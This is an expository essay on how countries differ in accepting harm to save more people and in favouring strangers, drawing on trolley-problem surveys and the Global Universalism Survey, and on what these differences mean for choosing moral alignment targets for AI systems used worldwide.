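# National differences in judgments about sacrificing some to save others, and what they imply for the moral targets of global AI systems

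## What are sacrificial judgments, and why do they matter for AI systems?

A sacrificial dilemma is a case in which harming one or a few people would save a larger number, and a sacrificial judgment is someone's answer to it. The best-known cases involve a runaway trolley, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in the 1960s as a puzzle about when killing is permissible. Psychologists have since put versions of it to many thousands of people in dozens of countries. AI systems now answer the same kind of question for users worldwide, so their developers have to either decide what those answers will be or leave them to chance.

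### The trolley cases

In Foot's case, the driver of a trolley with failed brakes can steer onto a side track, killing one workman instead of five. Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, compared this with a surgeon who could save five dying patients by cutting up one healthy visitor for his organs. Everybody she asked said that the driver may turn the trolley and that the surgeon may not operate. In both cases one person would die instead of five, and the trolley problem is, roughly, to explain why the answers differ.

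Survey researchers mostly use three cases. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) presented them to visitors to a public website in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*. In each case, an empty boxcar is rolling towards five people and a man can intervene. In Switch, he can divert the boxcar onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In Loop, the side track curves back towards the five, so diverting the boxcar saves them only because it hits the one person there and stops. In Footbridge, the man is on a bridge over the track and can push a large person beside him into the boxcar's path, slowing it enough to spare the five.

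Two features separate Switch from Footbridge. One is whether the death is a means of saving the five or only a side effect of saving them. Thomson's test for this was to suppose that the one person had vanished just before the agent acted. In Switch the man in blue could still save the five, so he is not using anybody, but in Footbridge he could not, because there would be nobody to push. Loop gives the same result as Footbridge, because without a body on the side track the boxcar would come round and kill the five anyway. Thomson did not conclude that diverting it in Loop is wrong, because she could not believe that an extra stretch of track makes a major moral difference. She took the case as a sign that her test was too simple. Awad and colleagues note that many ordinary respondents find it hard to decide whether the man intends the death in Loop or merely foresees it. Acceptance of Loop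 tends to fall between acceptance of the other two.

The other feature is personal force, which Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009), in *Pushing Moral Buttons*, defined as force that comes from the agent's own muscles and acts directly on the victim. Pushing someone with the hands or a pole counts, but shooting them does not, because an explosion propels the bullet. To separate the effect of force from those of touch and distance, the team gave each participant in New York and Boston one of four versions of Footbridge, in which the agent used his hands, a pole, a trap-door switch beside the victim, or a similar switch at a distance. Neither touch nor distance made a detectable difference, but respondents rated the push with the pole 0.4 standard deviations less acceptable than the nearby switch.

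Force did not matter by itself, though. In a further experiment, the team varied force and intention independently, and ratings were clearly lower in only one of the four cases, in which the agent deliberately shoved a man off a narrow bridge to get him out of the way. Respondents were about as willing to accept Loop as a version in which a heavy weight behind the victim, not his body, stops the trolley. In the team's reanalysis of 19 older dilemmas, however, harm as a means was rated lower than harm as a side effect even without personal force, which counts against the idea that people object to intended harm only when it involves such force. On a scale from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (obligatory), harm as a means averaged 2.92 with personal force and 3.58 without it, while harm as a side effect averaged more than 4.2 either way.

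Counting how many people accept a sacrifice also does not separate their reluctance to cause harm from their wish for the best outcome. Ludwig, Reisenzein and Hiemisch (2020), in *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations*, separated these motives with matched pairs of dilemmas. Each pair has a benefit version, in which the harm brings about the better outcome, and a no-benefit version, in which it does not and both motives favour refusing. Let *a* be the proportion of no-benefit versions in which a person rejects the harm, and *b* the proportion of benefit versions in which they reject it. The strength of the outcome motive is U = *a* − *b*, and that of the harm motive is D = *b* / (1 − U). Someone who rejects the harm in 90% of the no-benefit versions and 45% of the benefit versions has U = 0.45 and D ≈ 0.82. The three experiments suggest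 that making the harm a means to the better outcome raises D and lowers U, and that personal force does the same. Two populations could therefore accept a sacrifice at the same rate for quite different reasons.

### Why sacrifice is only half of utilitarianism

For years psychologists labelled every answer in favour of sacrifice "utilitarian". Utilitarianism is the theory that people should always act so as to produce the most well-being overall, counting everyone's well-being equally. Several studies found that people with psychopathic traits gave more "utilitarian" answers than others did, which is odd because utilitarians are supposed to care about everyone. In *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2017) argued that researchers had been studying only half of the theory, and arguably the less important half.

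A utilitarian departs from ordinary morality in two ways. She accepts instrumental harm, which means harming innocent people to bring about a greater good. She also accepts impartial beneficence, which means giving everyone's welfare equal weight, near or far, even at personal sacrifice. The standard trolley cases do not involve impartial beneficence, since the chooser gives up nothing and does not have to weigh family against strangers. A person can also hold either attitude without the other. Kahane and colleagues describe an altruist who gives most of her money to the poor and a kidney to a stranger but recoils from violently sacrificing one person for five. The old practice of labelling sacrificial judgments "utilitarian" would class her as strongly biased against utilitarianism, and a psychopath with no qualms about killing as strongly biased in its favour.

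### The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale

To measure the two dimensions separately, the same team built a questionnaire called the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale. They first collected more than 200 items from earlier studies, but most were variants of Switch and Footbridge. So they also drew on the philosophical literature, from Bentham and John Stuart Mill to present-day critics, and had 94 items after removing duplicates and unclear wording. Eleven professional philosophers, some utilitarian and some not, including Peter Singer, rated how well each item distinguished a utilitarian view from a non-utilitarian one. The team dropped or reworded items based on their comments, which left 77.

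They then recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and kept the answers of 960. They used exploratory factor analysis, which finds groups of items whose answers rise and fall together, and found four groups: impartial beneficence, instrumental harm, the rejection of traditional morality, and truth-telling and promises. They dropped truth-telling and promises partly because few people, utilitarian or not, think lying is always wrong. They dropped traditional morality because including it worsened the statistical fit, and because rejecting it is more a sign of being secular than of being utilitarian. They then trimmed the two remaining groups to nine items in total.

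The team confirmed the structure in a new sample of 282 people. The two-dimensional model scored 0.975 on a common index of fit, above the minimum of 0.95 the team had set. A one-dimensional model that still included the traditional morality items scored 0.454.

Respondents to the *Oxford Utilitarianism Scale* rate each item from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). One of the four instrumental harm items is the statement that harming an innocent person is right if it is the only way to help several other innocent people. One of the five impartial beneficence items is the statement that keeping spare money is wrong if an effective charity could put it to good use. The instructions printed with the scale are to average the odd-numbered items for impartial beneficence and the even-numbered ones for instrumental harm.

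Suppose a respondent answers 6, 5, 6, 4 and 4 to the odd items and 2, 1, 2 and 3 to the even ones. Her scores are 25/5 = 5.0 for impartial beneficence and 8/4 = 2.0 for instrumental harm. A second respondent scores 2.6 and 5.0. Both average 3.67 across all nine items, though their outlooks are nearly opposite. This is one reason Kahane and colleagues advise researchers to prioritize the two separate scores.

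Among the 282 people, the correlation between impartial beneficence and instrumental harm was only 0.14, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. In the earlier sample of 960 it was 0.04. Among 81 graduate students and academics in moral philosophy it was 0.75, so the two ideas fit together as a theory, though they are nearly unrelated in most people. They also differ in their links to personality. Empathic concern, a measure of sympathy for others, rose with impartial beneficence (0.33) and fell with instrumental harm (−0.16). Psychopathic traits rose with instrumental harm (0.30) and had no significant relation to impartial beneficence (0.09). People high in impartial beneficence pledged more of an imaginary $100 bonus to the poor abroad (0.40), while instrumental harm was unrelated to the amount pledged (0.03).

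The separation is not complete. People high in impartial beneficence also judged the sacrifice in trolley-like dilemmas somewhat less wrong, which puzzled the researchers given their earlier results. The impartial beneficence score combines three items on self-sacrifice, one on favouring the people close to oneself, and one on whether failing to help is as bad as harming. Someone could refuse to give up a kidney and still think a foreigner's life is worth as much as a neighbour's. Both lay samples were online workers, about four in five of whom had attended college. A scale that works in English may also not work in translation.

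### Targets, baselines and deployed systems

An alignment target is the standard that developers try to make an AI system's behaviour meet. In *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, Dönmez and Falenska (2026) distinguish the target from the values behind it. For example, respect for life is a value, whereas "set out both sides of a sacrificial dilemma and give no verdict" would be a target. When annotators sorted 281 papers on making language technology behave in socially desirable ways, their most common label for the target was "underspecified". In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) similarly argues that nobody can say whether a system is aligned without saying for whom, to what degree and by what standard.

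Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, separates the problem of deciding what the target should be from the problem of finding out what people want, and adds that people's wants may shift, partly because of AI systems. Surveys of moral judgment are evidence about what people think, but using that evidence to set a target requires a further argument.

A human baseline is the set of human answers against which researchers score a model's answers. Researchers already use such baselines in tests of ability. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes giving the AI system's tasks, under the same conditions, to a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations of AI models, asks evaluators to report how many people took part, their qualifications and how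 they were recruited.

Unlike a test of ability, a moral questionnaire has no answer key, so a higher score isn't necessarily better. If a model scores higher on instrumental harm than a group of people, its answers differ from theirs, and whether that difference is a fault depends on the alignment target. It is easy to treat any distance from the human average as an error, and the choice of comparison group then matters a great deal. Researchers have used the 282 online workers from the Oxford study as a yardstick for language models.

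Sacrificial judgments can come up in several ways for a deployed AI system. The examples here are invented. In the simplest case, a user asks for a verdict. She might describe Footbridge, or ask whether she should send her savings to a malaria charity when her brother is short of rent, which is a question about impartial beneficence. She can ignore the reply, but the system may be giving much the same reply to millions of other people, including in countries where most would find it obvious and others where most would find it offensive.

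A hospital might ask an AI system to draft its triage rules, which set who gets treated first when there is not enough treatment for everyone. Ludwig and colleagues describe a doctor with one dose of a drug left, enough to cure one severely ill patient or five others at an early stage of the same disease. If the doctor splits the dose among the five, the sixth patient's death is a side effect, as in Switch. People review a draft rule before anyone applies it, but it then governs many patients its writers never meet. The hospital would also have to decide whether to treat local residents before visitors from abroad.

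The third situation is an AI agent, a system that takes actions by itself. Ludwig and colleagues also imagine that a computer-controlled drip delivers the drug, and that the doctor only has to enter a command to redirect it from the one patient to the five. If an agent replaced the doctor, there might be no one to review the choice. Most surveys are an imperfect guide to this situation because some ask whether an act is acceptable and others whether the respondent would do it, which is not quite the same as asking what a machine may do on somebody's behalf. Personal force, at least as Greene and colleagues define it, doesn't apply either, because software can't exert muscular force. The distinction between a means and a side effect still applies, since an agent that took organs from one patient for five others would be using him just as the surgeon would.

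If people everywhere gave the same answers, a developer could fairly easily write a target for all of these situations. In all 42 countries that Awad and colleagues compared, respondents accepted sacrifice most often in Switch, less often in Loop and least often in Footbridge. But how readily they accepted it in each case varied a good deal from country to country, which raises the question of what a single system used in all of them should aim at.

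## How much do countries differ in accepting harm to save more people?

Most of the evidence comes from two large projects: a public website that reached people in many countries but could not control who took part, and a network of psychology laboratories that ran the same experiments in 45 countries. Together they provide good evidence that people nearly everywhere respond to the same features of a sacrificial dilemma. It is less clear how much countries differ in their overall willingness to sacrifice some people to save more, and why.

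### One order, different levels

Awad and colleagues collected responses between June 2017 and March 2019 through the Moral Machine, a website already popular for its dilemmas about driverless cars. Visitors who chose its "Classic" mode saw Switch, Loop and Footbridge in random order, in one of ten languages. About 70,000 people answered all three, and the team kept the 42 countries with at least 200 of these respondents.

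On average across these countries, 81% of respondents favoured the sacrifice in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge. Earlier surveys were too small to show whether every country follows this order. In Many Labs 2, a 19-country project, respondents in two countries accepted Loop slightly more often than Switch, but the typical sample was only 39 people per case. In the larger samples, every country followed the order.

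Acceptance fell by 9 percentage points from Switch to Loop and by 21 from Loop to Footbridge. If countries differed in the size of these drops only by chance, the differences would be smaller among countries with more respondents. That was true of the first drop, so it may be about the same size everywhere. Differences in the second drop were larger among countries with large samples, which suggests that culture influences how people respond to pushing the man.

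Overall acceptance also varied by country. Vietnam had the highest rate for Footbridge, slightly above 62%, according to *Small-scale utilitarianism*, in which Winking and Koster (2021) compared their own fieldwork with data from the 42 countries. Averaged across the three cases, acceptance was highest in Vietnam and lowest in China among the ten Asian countries, highest in the United States and lowest in Colombia in the Americas, and highest in Czechia and lowest in Belarus in Europe.

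The percentages may be higher than representative national samples would give. About a third of the visitors were young, college-educated men, and acceptance of Footbridge-type sacrifices has risen over recent decades, to between 45% and 60% among people born after 1990.

### The gap between East and West

Psychologists have often reported that people in Eastern countries accept sacrifice less readily than people in Western ones. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* (Jiang and Harvey, 2025) cites a survey by Ahlenius and Tännsjö in which 81% of American and 52% of Chinese respondents would act in Switch. The figures for Footbridge were 39% and 22%.

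Such surveys have mostly compared the United States with China or Japan. Awad and colleagues found the same gap between these countries, but they also found that the United States is among the most accepting Western countries, while China and Japan are among the least accepting Eastern ones. In their data, Vietnamese respondents were more willing to push the man than respondents in any Western country. Asian countries differ from one another more than Western countries do, so the Chinese result is a poor guide to how Indians or South Koreans would answer.

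Differences found within the West can also fail to replicate. One study found Russians less willing to sacrifice some people to save others than a mixed group of Americans, Canadians and Britons, but a larger survey of Russians and Americans did not find this difference.

### Driverless cars and three clusters of countries

In the main part of the Moral Machine site, visitors chose which of two groups a driverless car with failed brakes would kill. In *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues analysed about 40 million of these choices from 233 countries and territories. Worldwide, the strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

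The team then grouped countries with similar answers into three clusters, which they called Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for sparing the young was weaker in the Eastern cluster, and the preference for sparing humans over pets was weaker in the Southern one. People in more individualistic countries had a stronger preference for saving the larger number.

The car cases are closer to Switch than to Footbridge, because somebody dies whichever way the car goes and nobody's death is the means of saving anyone else. People in a country could strongly prefer saving more lives in these cases and still reject instrumental harm. The clusters have nevertheless become a standard way of grouping countries in this field, and AI researchers have scored language models against the same country data.

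### A controlled experiment in 45 countries

Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022), in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, tested whether the American findings on personal force and intention, described earlier, hold in other cultures. They collected complete answers from 27,502 people through the Psychological Science Accelerator, a network of laboratories that run studies jointly. They assigned each country to one of the Moral Machine's clusters, whose names are only loosely geographical. The Western cluster includes Brazil, Kazakhstan and Singapore, and the Southern cluster includes France, Hungary, Turkey and several Latin American countries.

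Participants rated how acceptable an act was from 1 to 9. The first experiment varied only personal force, comparing the pole and trap-door versions of Footbridge that Greene and colleagues had used. The second varied force and intention independently, using Switch, Loop, Footbridge and a case in which the bystander runs across a narrow bridge to reach a switch and knocks a man off on the way. This last case involves personal force, but the death is a side effect.

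Everyone then judged a second dilemma with the same structure, in which a speedboat driver can reach five drowning swimmers in time only if his passenger goes overboard.

The team measured the strength of the evidence with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is how many times more probable the data are if an effect exists than if it does not. The team counted values above 10 as strong evidence for an effect, values below 1/10 as strong evidence against one, and anything in between as inconclusive.

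Personal force passed this test in all three clusters, in both the trolley and speedboat versions. The effect was also similar in size across clusters. Among participants already familiar with such dilemmas, trolley ratings were lower with the pole than with the trap door by 0.35 standard deviations in the Eastern cluster, 0.40 in the Southern and 0.31 in the Western. Intention also passed. Neither Switch nor the trap-door case involves personal force, but people in every cluster were less accepting of the trap-door case, where the death serves as a means. The team found no evidence that touching the victim makes a difference beyond the force itself.

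The remaining question was whether force and intention together lower acceptance by more than the sum of their separate effects, as they had in the American data. Here the clusters diverged, as these Bayes factors from Bago and colleagues show:

| Version | Participants | Western | Southern | Eastern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley | Unfamiliar with such dilemmas | 1.5 × 10¹¹ | 9.4 | 0.6 |
| Trolley | Familiar ones included | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 3.1 × 10⁶ | 2.9 |
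| Speedboat | Unfamiliar with such dilemmas | 222 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Speedboat | Familiar ones included | 4.8 × 10⁷ | 1.1 | 0.4 |

None of the Southern or Eastern figures is below 1/10, so the experiment did not show that the combined effect is absent there. It may have had too few usable answers. The team's rules for removing participants who were careless, confused or familiar with trolley problems cut the sample by 81%. That left 690 people in the Southern cluster for the second experiment, instead of the planned 1,800. Participants in the Southern and Eastern clusters also found the dilemmas confusing more often than Western participants did. When the team included everyone, it found strong evidence for the combined effect in the Eastern cluster too, but only for the trolley. The speedboat results outside the West remained inconclusive.

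Bago and colleagues expected the combined effect to be stronger in collectivist countries, where people define themselves more by their groups. They reasoned that guilt and shame, which may explain the reluctance to use force, are more frequent and intense there. The Bayes factors were 1.2 for the trolley dilemma and 0.9 for the speedboat dilemma, which is almost no evidence either way. They also expected people in collectivist countries to accept sacrifice less overall, but found no evidence of this.

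Among individuals, scoring high on "vertical individualism", which covers attitudes such as wanting to win and seeing competition as a law of nature, was clearly linked to greater acceptance of sacrifice. So how competitive a person is may be more informative than whether their country counts as individualist.

Other features of a culture may still affect how much personal force matters. Couto, Pilati and Kakinohana (2025), in *Understanding How Moral Judgments Vary Across Cultures*, combined 57 samples from 23 countries. People generally preferred sacrifices that required no personal force, but this preference was weaker in countries with "tight" cultures, which have strict norms and little tolerance for breaking them. It was also weaker where people highly value mastery, or getting ahead through self-assertion.

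### Small-scale societies

Both projects recruited people with internet access, many of them students. Anthropologists and psychologists have put similar dilemmas to a few small communities whose members mostly grow their own food, and some of the results fall outside the range found in the 42 countries.

The Yali, who live in the highlands of Papua, in Indonesia, are at one extreme. Sorokowski and colleagues found that they rarely chose to sacrifice one man to save five, at a lower rate than any reported before. The researchers attribute this largely to fear of revenge, because a dead man's relatives may try to avenge him. Winking and Koster point out that a Yali man who refuses for this reason is weighing consequences, including some that the puzzle omits, rather than following a rule against killing. A low acceptance rate by itself therefore doesn't show that people care less about outcomes.

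Winking and Koster worked in a village of about 350 Mayangna and Miskito people in a forest reserve in Nicaragua. Besides the usual trolley cases, they used two cases with a cattle stampede. In one, a man can shut a gate to send the cattle towards one person and away from five. In the other, he can push another man off a fence into the gap so that his body stops the cattle. In the first of two studies, about 94% of those asked would act in Switch, and the same share would shut the gate. 78% would push the man in Footbridge, and 62% would do so in the cattle version. Of the 42 countries, only Vietnam exceeded any of these rates, with a Footbridge rate slightly above the villagers' 62%.

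In the second study, 120 villagers rated the same acts on a five-point scale from "very bad" to "very good". Switch averaged 3.70 and Footbridge 3.64, so there was almost none of the difference reliably found elsewhere. The villagers also did not judge it worse to call a man into danger than to let him walk into it unwarned. Most villagers volunteered comments about their ratings, and nearly three-quarters of the comments appealed to the number of lives. Some mentioned the work of burying five people, or the children five dead men would leave behind.

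The exact rates are uncertain. Of the villagers who took part in both rounds of the first study, 8.5% refused to act in the first round and 27.7% in the second. The researchers thought it unlikely that villagers were just agreeing with whatever they heard, because the first study had asked them to choose between acting and not acting. Even allowing for some error, the gap between the Yali and the Nicaraguan village is much too wide for "small-scale society" to be a useful category here. The village's results also cast doubt on whether the order of the three cases, though found in every country with enough internet users to test it, is universal.

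### Relational mobility

The explanation with the most statistical support is relational mobility, which is how easily people in a society can form new relationships and leave old ones. Awad and colleagues argue that people tend to see someone who endorses sacrifice as less trustworthy, and are less likely to choose them as a friend or partner. On this account, that matters little where relationships are easy to replace, but people who depend on the same relatives and neighbours for life have much more to lose, so they learn not to voice such opinions, and perhaps not to hold them.

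In the 23 countries with measures of relational mobility, its correlation with acceptance was 0.67 for Switch, 0.56 for Loop and 0.64 for Footbridge. The association remained when the team controlled for individualism, national income and religiosity. These estimates are rough because they come from only 23 countries. The 95% confidence interval for Loop runs from 0.20 to 0.79.

Most of the correlation between relational mobility and acceptance comes from Asia. Among the Asian countries alone, the correlations were 0.95, 0.83 and 0.93, but the reported significance levels imply that there were only six such countries. The other countries add little information because they clustered at the high end of both measures. Across six countries in one region, some other trait could easily vary along with relational mobility.

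The argument also depends on people everywhere distrusting those who endorse sacrifice. When Awad and colleagues wrote, researchers had shown this only in Western societies with high relational mobility. Smith and Apicella have since reported that the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, do not prefer social partners who reject sacrifice. The Nicaraguan village also fits the theory poorly. Nobody has measured its relational mobility, but its people live among kin and depend on one another's labour. That should make them cautious about endorsing sacrifice, yet they are among the most accepting groups on record.

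The opposite effect is also possible, as Awad and colleagues acknowledge. Where people can easily change partners, they also have to compete to be chosen, which might make them more careful to look trustworthy. The correlations are evidence against this alternative, but they cannot establish causation.

### What other people would think

If fear of disapproval holds people back, two groups might agree on how acceptable a sacrifice is but differ in their willingness to make it. Jiang and Harvey found roughly this pattern in 94 English and 94 Chinese participants. For each dilemma, participants estimated how many people out of 100 would find the act morally acceptable, then said how likely they would be to do it themselves.

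The two groups gave similar estimates of how many people would approve, but the Chinese participants were less likely to say they would act themselves, by about 0.28 standard deviations. Across both questions, the groups differed clearly in Switch (0.31 standard deviations) and hardly at all in Footbridge (0.07). Jiang and Harvey suggest that both groups recoil from pushing the man, and that concern about blame deters many Chinese participants from flipping the switch as well.

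Jiang and Harvey describe this explanation as speculative, since they did not measure how much anyone cared about disapproval. The Chinese sample was also younger, averaging 27 years old against 40, and had a higher proportion of women. In an earlier study that they cite, Chinese participants' most common reason for not acting in Switch was that they had no right to intervene. Jiang and Harvey take this as a sign of worry about blame. It could just as well reflect a sincere belief about what a bystander is entitled to do, which would make the difference a moral one.

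### Reluctance to act

A third possibility is that some populations are more reluctant to act at all. The usual trolley cases cannot distinguish this reluctance from respect for the rule against killing, because saving more people always requires acting and following the rule always requires doing nothing. *Beyond Trolleyology* (Gawronski and Ng, 2024) reviews research that separates the two using the CNI model (consequences, norms and inaction).

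The method uses four versions of each dilemma. The benefits of acting are either greater or smaller than the harms, and a moral norm either forbids the act or calls for it. In one variant of Footbridge, for example, a man is already falling and his body will stop the trolley, but a bystander could catch his arm. Someone who follows the norm of protecting people from harm would catch him, and would refuse to push him in the standard version. Someone who just prefers not to act would neither catch him nor push him.

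From the answers to all four versions, researchers estimate three numbers between 0 and 1. *C* is the probability that a person's answer follows the consequences. If it does not, *N* is the probability that it follows the norm. If it follows neither, *I* is the probability that the person chooses inaction. In a case like Switch, where the consequences favour acting and the norm forbids it, the probability of acting is

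P(act) = *C* + (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*).

Suppose two hypothetical countries both have *C* = 0.3 and *N* = 0.3, but *I* is 0.5 in one and 0.7 in the other. Acceptance would be 54.5% in the first and 44.7% in the second. A trolley survey would show a gap of almost ten points, even though the two populations do not differ in the weight they give to outcomes or to norms.

Gawronski and Ng describe two comparisons of American and Japanese participants. In both, the Japanese participants had a stronger preference for inaction. In the first, they were also less sensitive to consequences, and the groups did not differ in sensitivity to norms. In the second, the Americans were more sensitive to norms, and there was no reliable difference in sensitivity to consequences. Reluctance to act is therefore the only difference that appeared in both comparisons, but it is also what the method measures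 least reliably. When American participants repeated the test after a month, their two scores correlated at 0.41 for inaction, compared with 0.81 for consequences and 0.84 for norms.

This explanation doesn't extend to China. Chinese students in the second comparison were no more reluctant to act than the Americans, even though China is among the countries where people are least willing to accept sacrifice. Low acceptance may well have different causes in China and Japan. The familiar contrast between independent Americans and interdependent Japanese doesn't explain the results either. In the first comparison, the Americans scored higher on both independence and interdependence, and interdependence was unrelated to any of the three numbers.

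### Differences within countries

Most of the variation in these judgments is between people in the same country. In Jiang and Harvey's data, whether a participant was English or Chinese accounted for 1.0% of the variance in answers, an overall difference that was not statistically significant. Whether the case was Switch or Footbridge accounted for 6.9%. In *The Role of Self-Sacrifice in Moral Dilemmas* (2015), Sachdeva, Iliev and colleagues asked American and Indian students to rate several sacrifices from 1 to 6, including some in which the chooser would die. The Americans averaged 3.83 and the Indians 3.71, while individual ratings in each country had a standard deviation of about 1.5. Their analysis attributes 1.4% of the variance to culture after excluding variance due to the other factors, and the difference between the averages implies even less. However, only 24 of the students were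 American.

The instrumental harm scores that Bago and colleagues collected with the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale also differ little between clusters of countries. The supplement to *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* gives averages of 3.50 for the Western cluster, 3.40 for the Eastern and 3.34 for the Southern, on a scale from 1 to 7. The confidence intervals imply a standard deviation of roughly 1.2 among individuals, so the largest gap between clusters is about an eighth of a standard deviation. If the scale works equally well in every language, which is not a safe assumption, a person's cluster accounts for less than 1% of the variance in scores. Cluster averages hide differences between the countries in them.

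Some national gaps are larger, and the US–China survey by Ahlenius and Tännsjö is a useful high-end example because the two countries are so far apart. Four in five Americans accepted the sacrifice in Switch, compared with barely half of the Chinese. In a sample with equal numbers of Americans and Chinese answering at the survey's rates, nationality would account for about 9% of the variance in Switch and 3% in Footbridge. That is still enough to matter to anyone who wants to know what most people in a country think. But Chinese respondents were so evenly split on Switch that they disagreed among themselves about as much as people can on a yes-or-no question. On these figures, two Chinese respondents picked at random would give the same answer 50% of the time, and a Chinese and an American respondent 51% of the time.

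## How much do countries differ on helping strangers as much as their own?

A utilitarian accepts instrumental harm and also gives a stranger's welfare the same weight as her brother's. Economists have measured something close to this second attitude, which they call universalism, in better national samples than anyone has for the trolley cases. They measure it by how equally a person divides money between a member of their own group and a stranger. Countries differ in universalism, but not in the way many psychologists expected.

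### Dividing $1,000

The main evidence is the Global Universalism Survey, which Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2025) present in *Universalism*. They added a few questions to the 2020 Gallup World Poll, and 63,788 people answered them in 60 countries that hold about 85% of the world's population. Gallup chose respondents at random, interviewed nearly all of them by telephone, and weighted the results to make them nationally representative.

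Interviewers asked each respondent to imagine having earned $1,000 and having to split all of it between two other people with the same standard of living. The team converted the sum into local currency and adjusted it for national income. In two of the questions, respondents said how much they would give to someone close to them or like them, with the rest going to a random stranger from the same country. The first recipient could be a friend, a relative, a neighbour, or someone of the same religion or ethnic background. In a last question, respondents split the money between a random compatriot and a random person from anywhere in the world.

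Suppose a respondent gives $700 to her friend and $300 to a stranger, then splits the money equally between a stranger and someone who shares her religion. Her domestic score is the average percentage that went to the stranger, (30 + 50)/2 = 40. If she gives $650 to a compatriot and $350 to a foreigner, her foreign score is 35. Her overall score is the average of the two, 37.5, close to the worldwide average of 37. A score of 50 means equal division, and 0 means giving everything to the closer person.

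The team interprets these answers with a simple model in which a person gives weight *a* to the group member's welfare and weight *b* to the stranger's. If welfare rises with the logarithm of money, so that each extra dollar matters less the more someone already has, her best choice is to give the group member a share of *a*/(*a* + *b*). A 70 to 30 split in the group member's favor therefore implies that she weighs the group member's welfare about 2.3 times as heavily as the stranger's. Because doubling both weights would leave the split unchanged, universalism measures how a person distributes her concern, not how much she has, so someone who cares very little about anybody can still be a perfect universalist.

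People might favour their friends while believing they shouldn't. To check this, the interviewers asked half of the respondents to divide the money in the way they thought morally right. This lowered the average share for the closer person by only 0.6 percentage points, from 63.4%. Country averages under the two wordings had a correlation of 0.96. Most people who favour their own group seem to think they are right to, and the differences between countries are largely differences in moral opinion.

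### Where strangers get the most

The average share given to the more distant person ranged from about 26% in China, India and Israel to 46% in Ethiopia. Under the model, someone who divided the money like the average Chinese respondent would weigh the closer person's welfare 2.8 times as heavily as the stranger's, compared with 1.2 times for the average Ethiopian respondent. Universalism was relatively high in sub-Saharan Africa and Latin America, and low in East Asia, South Asia and Eastern Europe.

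As with the trolley cases, countries mostly ranked the groups in the same order but differed in how strongly they favoured closer people. In 55 of the 60 countries, people favoured relatives more than any other group. Most of the variation was again within countries. About 26% of respondents divided the money equally every time, while 6% always gave everything to the closer person. Country accounted for 8.4% of the variance in overall scores, more than most estimates for sacrificial judgments. Its true share could be higher, because careless or misrecorded answers add to the differences between individuals.

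Some answers were almost certainly wrong. In 11% of the decisions, the respondent apparently gave more to the stranger than to the closer person. Cappelen and colleagues compared these answers with a Gallup question about whether the respondent had helped a stranger in the past month. Among people who gave strangers up to half of the money, those who gave more were more likely to have helped one. Among people who gave strangers more than half, those who gave more were less likely to have done so. The team concluded that many of these answers had the two recipients the wrong way round, and reversed answers from 6.8% of respondents. Most commonly, these respondents had given everything to the more distant person every time.

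The correction makes little difference to most of the team's findings, but it greatly changes the ranks of a few countries. India is the third least universalist country with the correction and the most universalist without it. Vietnam ranks 52nd with it and 8th without it. China and Israel are at the bottom either way, so we can be much more confident in their low scores than in India's.

### Is the rich West unusually impartial?

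According to a popular theory in cultural psychology, associated with Joseph Henrich, people in rich Western countries are unusually impartial. One version attributes this to the medieval Western Church, which helped break up extended families and so left people more dependent on strangers. The evidence for Western impartiality had come from small samples or indirect measures.

In the survey, richer countries were slightly less universalist. The correlation between universalism and the logarithm of national income was weak (−0.24) and could be due to chance (*p* = 0.07). This is poor evidence that poverty makes people impartial, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that Western countries are much more universalist than others. The five most universalist countries were Ethiopia, Zambia, Nigeria, Zimbabwe and Brazil. Norway, the Netherlands, the United States and the United Kingdom came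 17th to 20th, and France and Germany 41st and 42nd.

The theory fits the results better if impartiality means treating foreigners like compatriots. Western Europeans were more even-handed when choosing between a foreigner and a compatriot than when choosing between people in their own country. The negative correlation with income also comes entirely from the domestic questions (−0.43); the foreign question shows none (−0.01).

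Western patterns were also a poor guide to differences within other countries. The team had predicted from earlier Western data that graduates and city dwellers would be more universalist. This was true in rich Western countries, but in low- and middle-income countries these groups were less universalist than other people. Universalists in rich Western countries also tended to want their governments to do more for the poor abroad and to be more open to immigration. In poorer countries, universalism explained very little of people's political views. Ethiopia's high score is therefore weak evidence that Ethiopians favour generous foreign aid.

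### Kinship, irrigation and democracy

One possible explanation for why some societies favour strangers more than others do is that people learn whatever attitude their economy rewards. Where they work and trade mainly with relatives, they benefit from putting relatives first. Irrigation may have a similar effect, because farmers who grow crops such as wetland rice need their neighbours' help to build and maintain the channels. Democracy might have the opposite effect, by getting people used to making decisions with fellow citizens they do not know.

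Cappelen and colleagues tested these ideas by correlating universalism with features of each country, first directly and then holding national income constant:

| Feature of the country | Correlation with universalism | With income held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Tight kinship ties among ancestors | −0.18 | −0.42 |
| Rate of cousin marriage | −0.32 | −0.44 |
| Ancestors' reliance on irrigation | −0.33 | −0.38 |
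| Share of Christians | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Democracy | 0.22 | 0.42 |

Every correlation is in the predicted direction. All are statistically significant when income is held constant, but without that control, the correlations for kinship ties and democracy are not. Several of these features also tend to occur together in the same countries, so the table cannot show which of them matters, or whether some other feature of those countries does. The kinship results fit the cause proposed by Henrich's theory fairly well, but the unusually impartial West that the theory was meant to explain mostly does not appear in the data.

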